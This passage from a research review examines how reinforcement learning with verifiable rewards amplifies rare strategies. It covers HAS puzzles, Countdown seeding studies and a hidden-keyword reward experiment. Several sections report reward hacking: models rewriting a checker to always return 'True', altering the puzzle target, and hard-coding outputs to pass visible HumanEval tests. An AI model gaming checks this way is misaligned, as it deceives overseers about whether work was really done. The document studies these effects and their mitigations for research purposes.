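The starting model may have had some chance of success despite a pass@128 of zero. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) applies a statistical rule of thumb that if n independent attempts all fail, the true success rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. For a single puzzle and 128 attempts, that is 2.3%. If the zero covers all 100 HAS test puzzles, the model failed 12,800 times, so its average success rate was probably below 0.023%. But a model with a true rate of 0.01% would still fail all 12,800 attempts 28% of the time.

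Differences between such small rates matter a great deal in training. Each step produced 48 × 16 = 768 rollouts, so a success rate of 0.01% yields one full solution about every 13 steps, or about 35 over the 450-step plateau. At one in a million, the first success would take about 1,300 steps on average. A warm-up that raised the rate from one in a million to one in ten thousand would not be visible on a chart of full solutions, but it could determine whether the next phase stalled or improved quickly.

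### Finding a rare strategy or building a skill

The all-or-nothing phase looks like amplification. With that reward, a group of 16 failures produces no update, and the researchers used no penalty for moving away from the starting model. So apart from momentum left over in the optimiser, all learning during the plateau must have come from groups with at least one full solution. The shape of the curve also fits amplification. If a strategy starts at 0.01% and follows the GRPO growth law, it is still below 1% for 90% of the steps it takes to reach 50%. A 450-step plateau would therefore be followed by a climb to 50% in about 50 steps.

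The jump also came earlier when the researchers saved successful answers and added up to three of them to the new rollouts each time the same puzzle came up again. This is the expected result if a shortage of successes caused the delay. The climb afterwards was slower than with plain GRPO, however. Showing the model which tests it had failed and letting it continue its answer could also make the jump come earlier, but training became less stable, and the model often stuck to its wrong solution.

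The warm-up is harder to classify. The starting model may have been able to produce full solutions on rare occasions, with partial credit making them more common, or partial credit may have taught it something it lacked, such as the syntax. An alternative warm-up somewhat supports the second possibility. The researchers trained the model on three basic families, then on either REGEX or COMPR, and finally on HAS. In COMPR, the factory reads the colours as a binary number and compares it with a threshold. REGEX and COMPR are about equally hard, but only the warm-up with REGEX led to near-complete mastery of HAS. REGEX and HAS both require the factory to keep track of a partly matched pattern, so the model apparently carried that skill over.

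The simplest version of amplification, in which reward on HAS puzzles raises success on HAS puzzles, does not fully explain this transfer. A broader version is still possible, in which a general strategy for tracking patterns was rare at first, became common because it earned reward on REGEX, and then appeared often enough on HAS to earn reward there.

Partial credit failed on a harder family, PREPEND, in which the factory must put given colours at the front of the tape. Painters add colours only at the back, so the factory has to add the new colours there and then move the entire original tape behind them. The share of passed tests rose a little, but the rate of full solutions stayed at zero, so training had none to reinforce.

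More sampling could clarify what the warm-up did on HAS. A million answers from the starting model, about as many as 1,300 training steps generate, would be enough to detect a success rate of a few in a million. If some of those answers were full solutions that used the trained model's method, the warm-up probably just made an existing strategy easier to find. If none were, while the warmed-up model succeeded once in ten thousand attempts, the case that the warm-up built a new skill would be much stronger.

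### Small gains multiplied over many steps

A success rate can also rise sharply without any rare strategy, if a solution needs many steps and each step becomes somewhat more reliable. If steps fail independently, a ten-step solution succeeds about 11% of the time (0.8^10) when each step is 80% reliable, and about 60% of the time (0.95^10) when each is 95% reliable.

| Accuracy per step | Success over 5 steps | Over 10 steps | Over 20 steps |
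|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 7.8% | 0.6% | 0.004% |
| 80% | 33% | 11% | 1.2% |
| 90% | 59% | 35% | 12% |
| 95% | 77% | 60% | 36% |
| 99% | 95% | 90% | 82% |

The success rate on problems with long solutions stays close to zero until the individual steps are already quite reliable. Wang and colleagues (not the team behind the two-phase account of planning) argue that RLVR creates new abilities by improving those steps. In their example, raising the accuracy of each of five steps from 30% to 70% lifts the success rate from 0.24% to 17%. At 0.24%, 128 attempts would all fail about 73% of the time, so a model that can often do each step would usually appear unable to solve the problem.

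To test the idea, the researchers invented notations for four algebraic systems, including one based on the moves of a Rubik's cube. They trained Llama, Qwen and Gemma models for 100 steps on single operations only, then tested them on problems that chained two to five operations. Of the problems that a model had failed in all 128 attempts before training, 22.6% reached a success rate of at least 12.5% afterwards, and the average success rate on these was about 60%. The product of the step accuracies also predicted success on whole problems fairly well, with correlations between 0.69 and 0.96.

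The models earned no reward on the chained problems, so the gain cannot come from amplifying successes on those problems. Part of the gain may come from learning the notation or the answer format, since even the reward on single operations started near zero. Comparing the models before and after training shows that small gains can add up to a large one, but it doesn't show that the change is sudden.

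Multiplication alone fits HAS poorly. The trained model's factory for blue-red-red-red has eight pullers with three exits each, so it needs 24 correct connections. If the model got each connection right independently, a full success rate of 0.01% would correspond to 68% accuracy per connection, a rate of 1% to 83%, and a rate of 50% to 97%. If accuracy per connection improved steadily, the rise from 1% to 50% would take about as long as the rise from 0.01% to 1%, which is too gradual to match the abrupt climb the researchers describe.

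However, learning should speed up during the all-or-nothing phase as full solutions become more common, because the model learns from a correct connection only when the whole factory passes. Multiplication and amplification can therefore operate together. The assumption of independence is crude, since a model that handles one mismatch correctly will probably handle the others too, but this correlation also makes a sharp rise more likely.

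### Easier problems that prepare harder ones

The theory of Huang and colleagues gives another reason for the long wait. In their setup, a small transformer can already perform each step but has to learn to chain the steps together. The task is to follow a state through a series of moves, with d possible states. On long problems, an untrained model reaches the right final state by luck about once in d attempts. These successes earn reward but carry almost no information about how to chain the moves. Shorter problems keep improving the model's ability to pick the right next move, even after its success rate on them has levelled off, until the longer problems become learnable.

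Huang and colleagues call this progression an implicit curriculum because no one arranges the problems in order. Its speed depends on the gaps in difficulty. Suppose each problem length is R times the previous one, and C is roughly the longest chain the model can learn from scratch. Ignoring logarithmic factors, their bounds imply that the model masters the longest problems at least d^(C²/(C + R)) times faster with moderate gaps than with very large ones, where d is the number of states. For C = 4 and R = 4, the factor is d², or 10,000 with 100 states. The theorem concerns the limit of very many states, so this number only illustrates how strongly spacing can matter.

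They also prove that supervised training with feedback on every step overcomes the barrier that stops outcome-only reward on long problems. The DELTA warm-up also gives finer feedback, but it scores a finished factory on many tapes rather than scoring each design step.

A similar progression could occur within HAS. The paper's examples include target sequences of three, four and five colours, and shorter sequences need fewer states. Success on the three-colour puzzles might prepare the model for the longer ones. Plotting success separately by length would test this. If success rose first on short sequences and later on longer ones, that would favour a curriculum. A simultaneous rise would suggest that the model had begun applying one general strategy across the family.

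### Does training only sharpen what the model can already do?

Many researchers doubt that RLVR creates new abilities. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (Yue et al., 2025) argues that training mainly makes a model more likely to give answers it could already produce. According to the summary in *RL Grokking Recipe*, the evidence was that the base model did better when each model had many attempts per problem (large k), along with comparisons of which problems the models could solve and how probable their answers were.

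However, a model can gain new abilities while its pass@k falls, because the change in pass@k reflects both problems gained and problems lost. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on competition mathematics. Some problems that the model had initially failed in all 256 attempts became solvable, mostly early in training, but a larger number of previously solvable problems were no longer solved. Between epochs 5 and 20 (an epoch is one pass through the training problems), average pass@1 on two harder test sets rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

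Chen and colleagues attribute the losses to continued training on problems the model can already solve. If one of eight rollouts succeeds, the success rate is perhaps 1/8, and the chance that 256 attempts all fail is then about 10^−15. More training on that problem cannot noticeably raise its pass@256, but it still concentrates probability on a few answers, which can hurt performance on other problems. Wang and colleagues saw a related loss in Llama and Gemma, which got worse during training at some single operations they had handled well before.

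Sampling noise can distort counts of problems that enter and leave the solvable set. A problem with a 0.3% success rate has a 54% chance of at least one success in 256 attempts, so two tests of the same model would disagree about it about half the time. Problems chosen for having no successes will also tend to show a few on a second test. Chen and colleagues analyse this noise separately, but their stronger evidence comes from an intervention. When they updated the model only on problems where all eight rollouts had failed, its pass@256 rose above the base model's on two benchmarks.

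This result also casts some doubt on the idea that learning has to start with a lucky success. Chen and colleagues gave failures a negative reward instead of comparing them only with other rollouts in the same group. Updates on these problems therefore made wrong answers less likely without reinforcing any correct ones, which can leave more probability for correct answers the model has not yet sampled. Under GRPO, the same groups would have provided no learning signal. However, the experiment doesn't isolate problems the model never solves, because a model that solves a problem 10% of the time still fails eight times in a row 43% of the time.

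In *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, Bangera and Gupta (2026) looked for changes inside OLMo-2-1B on grade-school arithmetic, using 13 checkpoints from training steps 200 to 2,600. Pass@1 rose from 58.0% to 61.3% and pass@256 from 94.5% to 96.9%. They then planted errors in correct solutions and trained simple classifiers to detect them from the model's internal activations. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the classifiers scored between 0.80 and 0.84 at every checkpoint for one type of error, and their scores for two other types were similarly flat. Another classifier scored 0.93 at telling early checkpoints from late ones at the final answer, but could hardly tell them apart in the middle of the reasoning.

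Bangera and Gupta conclude that training changed which answers the model gave, not how it represented errors. That supports sharpening in this case, but the model could already solve almost all the problems given enough attempts, and pass@256 rose by about three problems out of 128. The first checkpoint comes after 200 training steps, so any earlier change can't be observed. The model also didn't make a sudden leap comparable to the one on HAS.

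Sharpening therefore seems to describe well what happens on problems that a model already solves occasionally, but it describes HAS less completely. Part of the disagreement is about when an ability counts as new. Wang and colleagues count an ability as absent if the model fails despite extensive sampling. By that standard, HAS is a new ability at 128 attempts per puzzle, but it might not be at a million. For the amplification account, the relevant number of attempts is the number of rollouts the training run itself generates.

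## One number puzzle, learned by reasoning and by cheating

Nobody knows whether the starting model already used the winning strategy, even very rarely, on the HAS puzzles. Researchers can avoid this uncertainty by fine-tuning a model on examples of a behaviour, then starting reinforcement learning and watching whether the behaviour spreads. Two groups have done this with Countdown, a number puzzle from a television game show. One group's examples contained useful reasoning habits, and the other's contained a small amount of cheating.

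In Countdown, the player must reach a target by adding, subtracting, multiplying or dividing the given numbers, using each exactly once. Given 25, 30, 3 and 4 and a target of 32, one solution is (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. Four numbers allow up to 7,680 expressions (24 orders, 5 ways of placing brackets and 64 choices of operations), though many are equivalent, so a correct one is hard to guess. Checking an expression is easy.

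### Why Qwen improved and Llama didn't

In *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* (2025), Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues trained two base models of similar size, Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, on puzzles with three or four numbers. They used PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization), the older method that GRPO simplifies, for 250 steps, with 256 puzzles per step and four rollouts per puzzle. A correct answer earned a reward of 1, and correct formatting earned 0.1. Both models started with similarly low accuracy, but around step 30 Qwen's answers became much longer and more accurate. Qwen finished at about 60% accuracy and Llama at about 30%.

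To explain the difference, the researchers used GPT-4o-mini to count four habits in the models' answers: checking a result against the goal (verification), abandoning an approach that isn't working (backtracking), dividing the problem into smaller steps (subgoal setting), and working back from the target (backward chaining). Before training, Qwen showed all four substantially more often than Llama did, and more often than the far larger Llama-3.1-70B, which still rarely backtracked. Qwen's verification and backtracking increased as its accuracy rose, whereas Llama showed little of either throughout training.

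Qwen's jump therefore didn't depend on finding an extremely rare strategy. Late in training, Qwen stopped writing explicit checks such as "8*35 is 280 which is too high" and instead tried one expression after another until it found the answer. A count of explicit checks would then fall even though the model was still checking.

In Countdown, backtracking helps by giving the model more attempts, and verification helps it recognize when to stop. If each attempt independently has a 10% chance of being right, five attempts find a solution 41% of the time. The model earns no reward for either habit unless its final answer is correct.

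### Teaching Llama the habits first

Gandhi and colleagues then gave Llama the habits it lacked. They had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write several sets of Countdown solutions, each with 1,000 examples. One set showed all four habits, another showed only backtracking, and three others paired backtracking with one other habit. Each time, they fine-tuned Llama on one set before running the same reinforcement learning. Llama improved greatly with every set and now matched or exceeded Qwen.

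Longer answers alone didn't produce this gain. When the examples contained empty reasoning, or placeholder text as long as the real solutions, accuracy stayed at about 30% to 35%. Examples with empty reasoning also made Qwen stop using its own habits. More surprisingly, Llama did equally well when every example showed the habits but ended in a wrong answer. What it needed from the examples was apparently a way of searching rather than correct solutions. (Claude probably failed more often on harder puzzles, so the wrong examples may also have contained longer searches.)

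In the model trained on examples of all four habits, reinforcement learning made backtracking and verification more common, and subgoal setting and backward chaining less common. This fits amplification, because all four habits came from the same examples and were trained in the same run, but only the two most useful for trial and error became more common. However, subgoal setting and backward chaining each survived when the examples paired it only with backtracking. Reinforcement learning may have preserved them as part of a successful strategy, much as it made Alice's unrewarded refusals more common in the experiment by Barzdukas and colleagues.

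The empty examples lacked arithmetic as well as the habits, a weakness that a second experiment partly addresses. The researchers selected mathematical web pages with and without the habits and used a larger Qwen model to rewrite both groups in the same question-and-answer format. They then continued pretraining two copies of Llama, each on 8.3 million tokens from one group. After reinforcement learning, the copy trained on pages with the habits performed about as well as Qwen, while the other improved only a little.

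*How Much Backtracking is Enough?* (2025) makes a more direct comparison, using worked solutions with different numbers of backtracks. Across three models, examples with one backtrack gave the best results on Countdown after reinforcement learning. Sudoku benefited from many more, and Arc-1D, a pattern puzzle, worked best with none. In a preliminary test on MATH with a half-billion-parameter model, one backtrack raised accuracy from 20.8% to 25.7%. How much a habit helps therefore depends on the task, which may be why reinforcement learning strengthened backtracking here but eliminated the "wait" that Kou and colleagues had taught their model.

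*SkillFactory*, a method presented at ICLR 2026, creates such examples by rearranging the model's own samples, so they don't have to come from a stronger model.

Gandhi and colleagues also argue that some of these habits may be necessary for this kind of improvement, because reinforcement learning can only amplify behaviour that appears in successful answers. Their results show that the habits help greatly, but don't rule out that Llama could have acquired them by itself in a run longer than its 256,000 rollouts. Every example in the habit sets showed the intended behaviour, so backtracking was probably common by the time reinforcement learning began. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about how a very rare habit takes hold.

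### A version of the puzzle that allows cheating

*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) turns the puzzle into a small programming task. The model receives one file with the numbers, the target and a blank space for the expression, and another with the function that checks the answer. It must return both files, so it can either solve the puzzle or change the files until the check passes. In training, the model is rewarded for passing the returned check, plus a basic reward for formatting. The researchers also test each answer against the original puzzle, but this "true" result doesn't affect the reward. They count an answer as cheating if it passes the returned check but fails the original puzzle, which lets them measure reward hacking exactly.

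The paper shows two models cheating on the same puzzle, in which the goal is to make 57 from 6, 83, 96 and 10. Neither model found the solution 83 − 96 ÷ 6 − 10. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which had gone straight into reinforcement learning, reached 175 with 96 + 83 + 6 − 10 and changed the target to 175. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which had first been fine-tuned on examples that included cheating, replaced the check with a function that always returned "True" and left the expression empty.

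The cheating examples arose by accident. Khalifa and colleagues had OpenAI's o4-mini write about 16,000 solutions, and it occasionally cheated when it couldn't solve a puzzle. They kept the 15,599 solutions that passed the returned check, which is a common way to remove bad examples but could not remove successful cheats. Those made up about 1.2% of the solutions they kept, or roughly 187.

The experiments used eight Qwen and Llama models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. Reinforcement learning used GRPO on 4,000 new puzzles for about 625 steps, with 32 puzzles per step and eight rollouts per puzzle. Without the preliminary fine-tuning, only Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B learned to cheat. The other six became better at solving the puzzle.

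Fine-tuning on the o4-mini solutions changed the outcome for several of those six models. They still almost never cheated at the start of reinforcement learning, but most began exploiting the check within 100 steps. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B reached cheating rates of 80% to 90% during training and more than 96% in the final evaluation. Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen2.5-Coder-3B stayed below 20%, and Llama-3.1-8B hardly cheated.

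Khalifa and colleagues ran the most informative control on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. When they removed the 1.2% of examples that showed cheating and repeated the same training, cheating stayed near zero throughout. Those examples, rather than fine-tuning in general, therefore led this model to cheat.

### How a few examples could have such a large effect

If the fine-tuned model cheats at about the same rate as in its fine-tuning examples, 1.2%, each training step will have about three cheats among its 256 rollouts. The chance of at least one in the first step is about 95%. The examples therefore remove nearly all of the wait for the model to discover cheating, and reinforcement learning only has to amplify it.

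The cheating probably also appears on the puzzles where GRPO reinforces it most. The teacher, o4-mini, cheated when it couldn't find a solution, so a model that copies it will cheat mainly on puzzles it finds hard. A rare strategy grows fastest under GRPO on those puzzles because honest attempts mostly fail. Even a model that solves most puzzles could therefore learn to cheat from the hardest ones.

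Smaller models needed a higher proportion of cheating examples. Cheating emerged reliably at 5%, and the researchers also tested 10% and 20%. They raised the proportion by removing honest examples. If they kept all 187 or so cheating examples, the 5% set had about 3,700 examples in total and the 20% set about 900. The models may have cheated more because they saw a higher proportion of cheating, or because they had less practice at solving the puzzle and so gained more from cheating. Keeping the number of honest examples fixed would separate the two explanations.

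The two models that cheated without the o4-mini examples are more likely to have discovered cheating during reinforcement learning. They changed the numbers or the target, whereas the fine-tuned models rewrote the check, as their examples had shown. However, pretraining could have taught the two models similar tricks. Counting cheats in a large sample of their outputs from before reinforcement learning would show how rare this behaviour was.

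### What happened to honest solving

The true reward is the share of answers that solve the original puzzle. When the models began to cheat, it stopped improving in Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B and fell in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, a problem the training reward would not have shown.

These models could learn to solve the puzzles honestly. With the cheating examples removed, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct reached a true reward of about 0.78. A cheat that always works still earns 0.22 more on average than honest attempts that succeed 78% of the time, and the gap is larger earlier in training, when honest attempts fail more often.

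Khalifa and colleagues changed this gap by reducing the reward for a detected cheat by 0.25, 0.50 or 0.75, starting from the same fine-tuned model each time. All three penalties kept cheating below 20% and let honest solving continue to improve, and larger penalties suppressed cheating more. Even the smallest penalty lowered the reward for a detected cheat to 0.75, slightly less than the 0.78 that honest solving eventually earned. Since only the reward changed, this is good evidence that reward drove the spread of cheating.

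Instructions not to tamper with the check also reduced cheating, but they reduced honest solving too. The true reward fell to zero with the stricter wording and settled near 40% with the milder one. So a low cheating rate doesn't by itself show that a model has gone back to doing the task.

### Cheating on other programming tasks

Khalifa and colleagues next tested three models on HumanEval, a collection of short Python problems. They showed each model up to three tests per problem and hid the rest. When an answer passed the visible tests but failed the hidden ones, they used another language model, GPT-5-nano, to judge whether the answer was a cheat, for instance a program with the expected outputs copied into it. They then calculated the share of confirmed cheats among all answers that passed the visible tests.

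For Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, this share rose from 4% before fine-tuning to 41% after reinforcement learning on Countdown-Code. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, it rose from 3% to 38%. For Qwen3-8B, it was 3% after fine-tuning and 17% after reinforcement learning, so most of the increase came during reinforcement learning. On harder problems from LeetCode, a programming practice site, the final rates were between 10% and 14%.

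An earlier version of the paper reported similar HumanEval rates with the models swapped, at 41% for Qwen3-8B and 16.7% for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B. The overall increase is therefore more trustworthy than the ranking of the models. The cheating share is also a flawed measure, because it can rise when fewer honest answers pass the visible tests, even if the number of cheats stays the same.

The fine-tuned models cheated on Countdown-Code by rewriting the check, and on HumanEval by writing programs tailored to the visible tests. For example, a function that should find a number's largest divisor just returned 1, which was correct for both visible tests. Khalifa and colleagues conclude that the models learned a general tendency to exploit the reward. The tendency may be narrower than that, because the two tasks share a format and nearly the same instructions, including the statement that only passing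 the test counts.

### The two designs compared

| | Gandhi and colleagues | Khalifa and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Two base models with 3 billion parameters | Eight models with 3 to 8 billion parameters |
| Examples before reinforcement learning | 1,000 per set, written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 15,599, written by o4-mini |
| Share showing the behaviour | 100% | 1.2% |
| Reinforcement learning | PPO, 250 steps | GRPO, about 625 steps |
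| Rollouts per step | 1,024 | 256 |
| Reward | Correct answer, plus a small formatting bonus | Returned check passes, plus a formatting reward |
| Does the behaviour earn reward by itself? | No, only by leading to a correct answer | Yes |
| Result without the examples | Llama reached about 30% accuracy | Six of eight models did not learn to cheat |
| Result with the examples | Llama matched or exceeded Qwen's 60% or so | Two models cheated more than 96% of the time, while one hardly cheated |

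The studies differ in too many ways for their results to show whether reasoning or cheating spreads faster. The most important difference for the learning dynamics is whether the behaviour earns reward by itself. A model that rewrites the check gets the reward even if it is bad at arithmetic. Backtracking earns reward only if the model can also calculate, so its value can change during training, as in the two-phase account of planning.

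The clearest abrupt changes are Qwen-2.5-3B's rise in accuracy and answer length around step 30 and the spread of cheating in the fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The Qwen3 models took up cheating more slowly, and Llama-3.2-3B, without the reasoning examples, made only limited progress. These descriptions are imprecise because neither study dates the change by a fixed threshold. Khalifa and colleagues also smoothed the curves for the models without preliminary fine-tuning, which makes any jump look more gradual. They tested the models on HumanEval only before training, after fine-tuning and after reinforcement learning, so those results can't show how suddenly the cheating spread.

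### What seeding can prove

If adding examples of a behaviour makes it spread during later reinforcement learning, and removing them prevents this, then reinforcement learning amplified something the model already had. Together, the studies support this argument, which applies equally well to backtracking and to cheating. The controls in both studies make it unlikely that fine-tuning alone was responsible.

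However, two models learned to cheat without the o4-mini examples, and Llama-3.1-8B did not learn to cheat even with them, so seeding is neither necessary nor sufficient. The Llama result is hard to explain by rarity and reward alone, because cheating earned full reward. Even if only 0.1% of answers cheated at first, the run's 160,000 rollouts would have contained about 160 cheats. Either fine-tuning barely raised the model's cheating rate, or something else stopped the behaviour from spreading. Sampling the fine-tuned model many times before reinforcement learning would help decide between these explanations.

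The larger limitation is that seeding replaces the discovery stage, so it shows what happens once a strategy is available but not how long a model would take to find it. Neither study measured how a strategy's starting frequency affects the time it needs to take over, which is where the growth laws differ most. A fairer comparison of reasoning and cheating would seed backtracking and tampering in the same model at the same low rate and let them compete on Countdown-Code.

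## A planted keyword that earns hidden reward

Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints*, a research post from May 2026 that was not peer-reviewed, reports how long behaviours with different starting frequencies took to take over, which the Countdown studies did not measure. The company, which offers reinforcement learning as a hosted service, trained a model with a hidden extra reward for text containing an arbitrary word, such as "silver".

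An arbitrary word makes a clean test because it is neither good nor bad in itself, and a simple search shows whether a text contains it. The model can also write the word from the start, so a sudden rise in its use can only come from discovery and amplification. On the HAS puzzles, a sudden rise might have come from learning a new skill.

The model, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, has about one billion parameters and was trained for 100 steps with 128 rollouts per step. Most prompts asked for a short text, for example on the benefits of exercise, and listed up to nine requirements, such as using no commas or writing exactly five sentences. A program checked these requirements and gave the text a visible score. The hidden score was 1 if the text contained the secret word, which the prompt never mentioned, and 0 otherwise. The training reward was a weighted average of the two scores, but Prime Intellect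 does not report the weighting.

### Starting frequency and takeover time

To study frequency, the company used a simpler prompt that asked only for a story about an ancient forest. It trained the model separately on each of six words and recorded when the word first appeared in half of the stories. "Whisper" was in 83.59% of them before training, so it was already past half at step 0. The table shows the results for the other five words beside the predictions of the three growth laws.

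| Secret word | Share of stories before training | Steps to 50%, observed | Plain gradient | GRPO | Natural gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forgotten | 7.81% | 11 | 11 (by construction) | 11 (by construction) | 11 (by construction) |
| Midnight | 1.56% | 18 | 47 | 27 | 18 |
| Ocean | 0.47% | 44 | 147 | 51 | 24 |
| Copper | 0.31% | 45 | 220 | 63 | 26 |
| Tuesday | 0.16% | over 100 (47.7% at step 100) | 420 | 87 | 29 |

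These predictions come from separate arithmetic, not from Prime Intellect. The arithmetic uses the exact solutions of the growth laws and sets the time unit so that each law gives 11 steps for "forgotten".

No law fits every row. The natural gradient predicts "midnight" exactly, but it also predicts that "Tuesday" will take over in about 29 steps. The plain gradient is far too slow for every row. The GRPO law comes closest overall, although it is too slow for "midnight" and "copper" and too fast for "Tuesday".

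Prime Intellect's description of the pattern doesn't match its figures well. It reports that above a frequency of about 1%, each doubling of frequency saves 3 to 5 steps, and that the relationship flattens below 1%. But halving the frequency from 0.31% to 0.16% added more than 55 steps, so the delay grew more steeply among the rare words. The post also describes rare words as following the same exponential takeoff as common ones, only later. Exponential growth at the same rate for all words is the natural-gradient law, which fails for the rare ones.

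### How rare were the rare words?

The frequencies may be the weakest part of the data. Prime Intellect does not report how many stories it sampled before training, but the smallest sample that would produce all six percentages is 640 stories, or five batches of 128. If it sampled 640, the model wrote "Tuesday" in one story, "copper" in two and "ocean" in three.

Such small counts give only very rough estimates of the true rates. The 95% confidence interval for one occurrence in 640 is 0.004% to 0.87%. For two and three occurrences, the intervals are about 0.04% to 1.1% and 0.1% to 1.4%. The three words could even have been equally common. In that case, the difference between 45 steps and more than 100 would be due to chance or some property of the words other than rarity.

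This uncertainty is large enough for the GRPO law to fit all five observed times. It does so if the true starting rates, from "forgotten" to "Tuesday", were 6%, 2.5%, 0.45%, 0.43% and 0.09%, each of which lies within the 95% range for its word. The plain gradient is harder to fit to the times. Even with "forgotten" at the bottom of its range, "midnight" would have to start at about 3.4%, and its ten occurrences in 640 make any rate above 2.9% unlikely.

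The natural-gradient law could still hold if much of the delay was spent waiting for the first rewarded example. At a rate of 0.16%, about one in five batches of 128 stories contains "Tuesday", so the first rewarded example should arrive within a few steps. Most of the 100 steps would then be slow amplification rather than the "search" that Prime Intellect suggests. At a true rate of 0.01%, however, the first example would take 78 steps on average, and the natural-gradient law predicts another 41 steps to reach 50%. The total of 119 is not far from what happened. Sampling a few thousand more stories from the untrained model would help to decide between these explanations.

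### Which law should have applied?

The training method should in principle determine the law. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) proves that when rewards are 0 or 1 and k of the G rollouts in a group pass, the GRPO update equals the standard deviation of the group's rewards, √(k(G − k))/G, multiplied by a term that contrasts the passing rollouts with the failing ones. Without GRPO's division by the standard deviation, the multiplier is the standard deviation squared, which is much smaller when successes are rare. In a simulation with 6,000 prompts, GRPO raised the average solve rate on the hardest quarter of prompts to 99% in 150 steps, while the version without the division reached 88%.

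By default, Prime Intellect's training software subtracts the group's average reward and does not divide by the standard deviation. If the keyword runs used this setting, the plain-gradient law should have applied, but it fits worst. The optimiser, which turns gradients into weight changes, may be the reason. Common optimisers such as Adam enlarge the step when recent gradients have been small, which would help a rare word much as GRPO's division by the standard deviation does.

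The GRPO law may also fit well only by coincidence, because it assumes large groups. Bay and Yearick calculate that with groups of eight and a success rate of 5%, the average update is only 54% of its large-group value, since many groups contain no success. The shortfall grows as successes get rarer. In a group of eight with a single success, the multiplier is √7/8, and the chance of such a group is about 8p, where p is the success rate, so the average update to the logit is about 2.6p instead of √p. At a success rate of 0.16%, that is roughly a tenth of the large-group value.

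With small groups, GRPO therefore also makes a very rare strategy's probability p grow at a rate proportional to p², as the plain gradient does, but with a larger constant. Recalculating the takeover times for groups of eight, with "forgotten" still fixed at 11 steps, gives about 41 steps for "midnight", 180 for "copper" and 345 for "Tuesday", all much too long. The post gives no group size, but the example configuration in *Advanced Configurations*, part of Prime Intellect's hosted-service documentation, uses eight rollouts per prompt.

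### A word can bring a different story with it

The words differed in rarity and also in how well they fit a story about an ancient forest. Prime Intellect chose them to range from a good fit to a poor one, so the rare words were mostly also the ones that fit poorly. When the model learned to write "Tuesday", nine other tracked words changed in frequency by more than five percentage points. "Iron" rose by 20 points, "seven" by 12 and "river" by 10, while "crystal" and "lantern" became less common. The model had apparently moved from fairy tales towards adventure stories, where a named weekday is less out of place. Learning to write "copper" caused almost no such changes, because a copper key or copper-coloured leaves fit into any forest story.

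This resembles the experiment by Barzdukas and colleagues, in which Alice's refusals spread along with her rewarded answers. It also offers another explanation for the slow rise of "Tuesday". If the word fits naturally only in an uncommon kind of story, the model may have had to change the whole story rather than just insert the word. Comparing words that fit equally well but differ in frequency would separate the effect of rarity from that of awkward fit.

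### Competition with the visible task

In a second set of runs, the company kept the secret word the same but changed how it calculated the visible score. The prompts were identical, so differences in task wording cannot explain the results.

| How the program scored the visible task | Visible score during training | Steps until half the texts contained the word |
|---|---|---|
| All requirements had to pass | Stuck near 0 | 38 |
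| Only the easiest requirement counted | 1.0 from the start | 47 |
| Any one requirement was enough | 1.0 from the start | 51 |
| Average over all requirements | Rose from 0.67 to 0.95 | 58 |
| Average over seven requirements | Rose from 0.72 to 0.9 | 77 |

The word spread fastest when the visible task was unreachable, somewhat more slowly when the model had already solved it, and slowest when the model could still improve. Prime Intellect attributes this to competing gradients. Each rollout provides little more information than whether it scored above or below the group average. Visible scores largely determine that comparison when they differ between rollouts, but when every rollout gets the same visible score, whether 0 or 1, only the secret word separates the better rollouts from the worse ones.

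The idea is plausible but incomplete. If the presence of "silver" is unrelated to how well a text meets the requirements, the visible scores cancel out on average under the plain gradient. They add noise to the push on "silver" but should not systematically slow it down. Dividing by the standard deviation does create competition, because varied visible scores enlarge the divisor. If both scores have a weight of one half and the visible scores have a standard deviation of 0.1, that variation makes the push about 30% weaker when 1% of texts contain the word, and about 70% weaker when 0.1% do. An optimiser that scales its steps to the size of recent gradients could have a similar effect.

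Competition would also arise if inserting the word lowered the visible score. A clumsy insertion can break a requirement, which lowers the score of a model that already has full marks but not that of a model stuck at zero. This could explain why the word spread faster on the unreachable task than on the solved ones, even though neither offered any improvement to compete with.

In one variation, Prime Intellect added a requirement that no word contain the letter "v", so every text with "silver" failed it. The word still spread more readily than before. According to Prime Intellect, so many English words contain a "v" that the visible score soon stopped improving, which left the secret word as the only way to earn more reward. A rule against a known exploit could therefore backfire if it also makes the intended task much harder.

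Instructions in the prompt gave less consistent results. Telling the model not to write about metals or metallic colours brought the takeover forward from step 64 to step 41, perhaps because mentioning metals made the model more likely to write about them. In a model with three billion parameters, the same instruction moved the takeover from step 66 to step 53. Telling the model that it could optimise for any scoring pattern brought the takeover forward to step 51 in the smaller model, but in the larger one the takeover did not happen within 100 steps. Khalifa and colleagues found that a prohibition had the opposite effect on Countdown-Code, where telling the model not to tamper reduced cheating. Their instruction named the exploit itself, while the one about metals named only a related topic.

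The post does not report repeat runs, so it is hard to tell which of these differences are real. The gap between 38 and 77 steps probably is, but the one between 47 and 51 could easily be chance. The run with no extra instruction took 64 steps and the standard scoring run took 58, so if these two had the same settings, runs with identical settings can differ by at least six steps.

### Why reward variance peaks halfway

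Prime Intellect also tracked how much the hidden score varied within groups. The variance was near zero while "silver" was rare. It climbed as the share of texts containing the word rose to about half over roughly 20 steps, then fell back towards zero as nearly every text came to contain it. In every run where the word took over, the variance peaked within two steps of when the share rose above 50% and stayed there.

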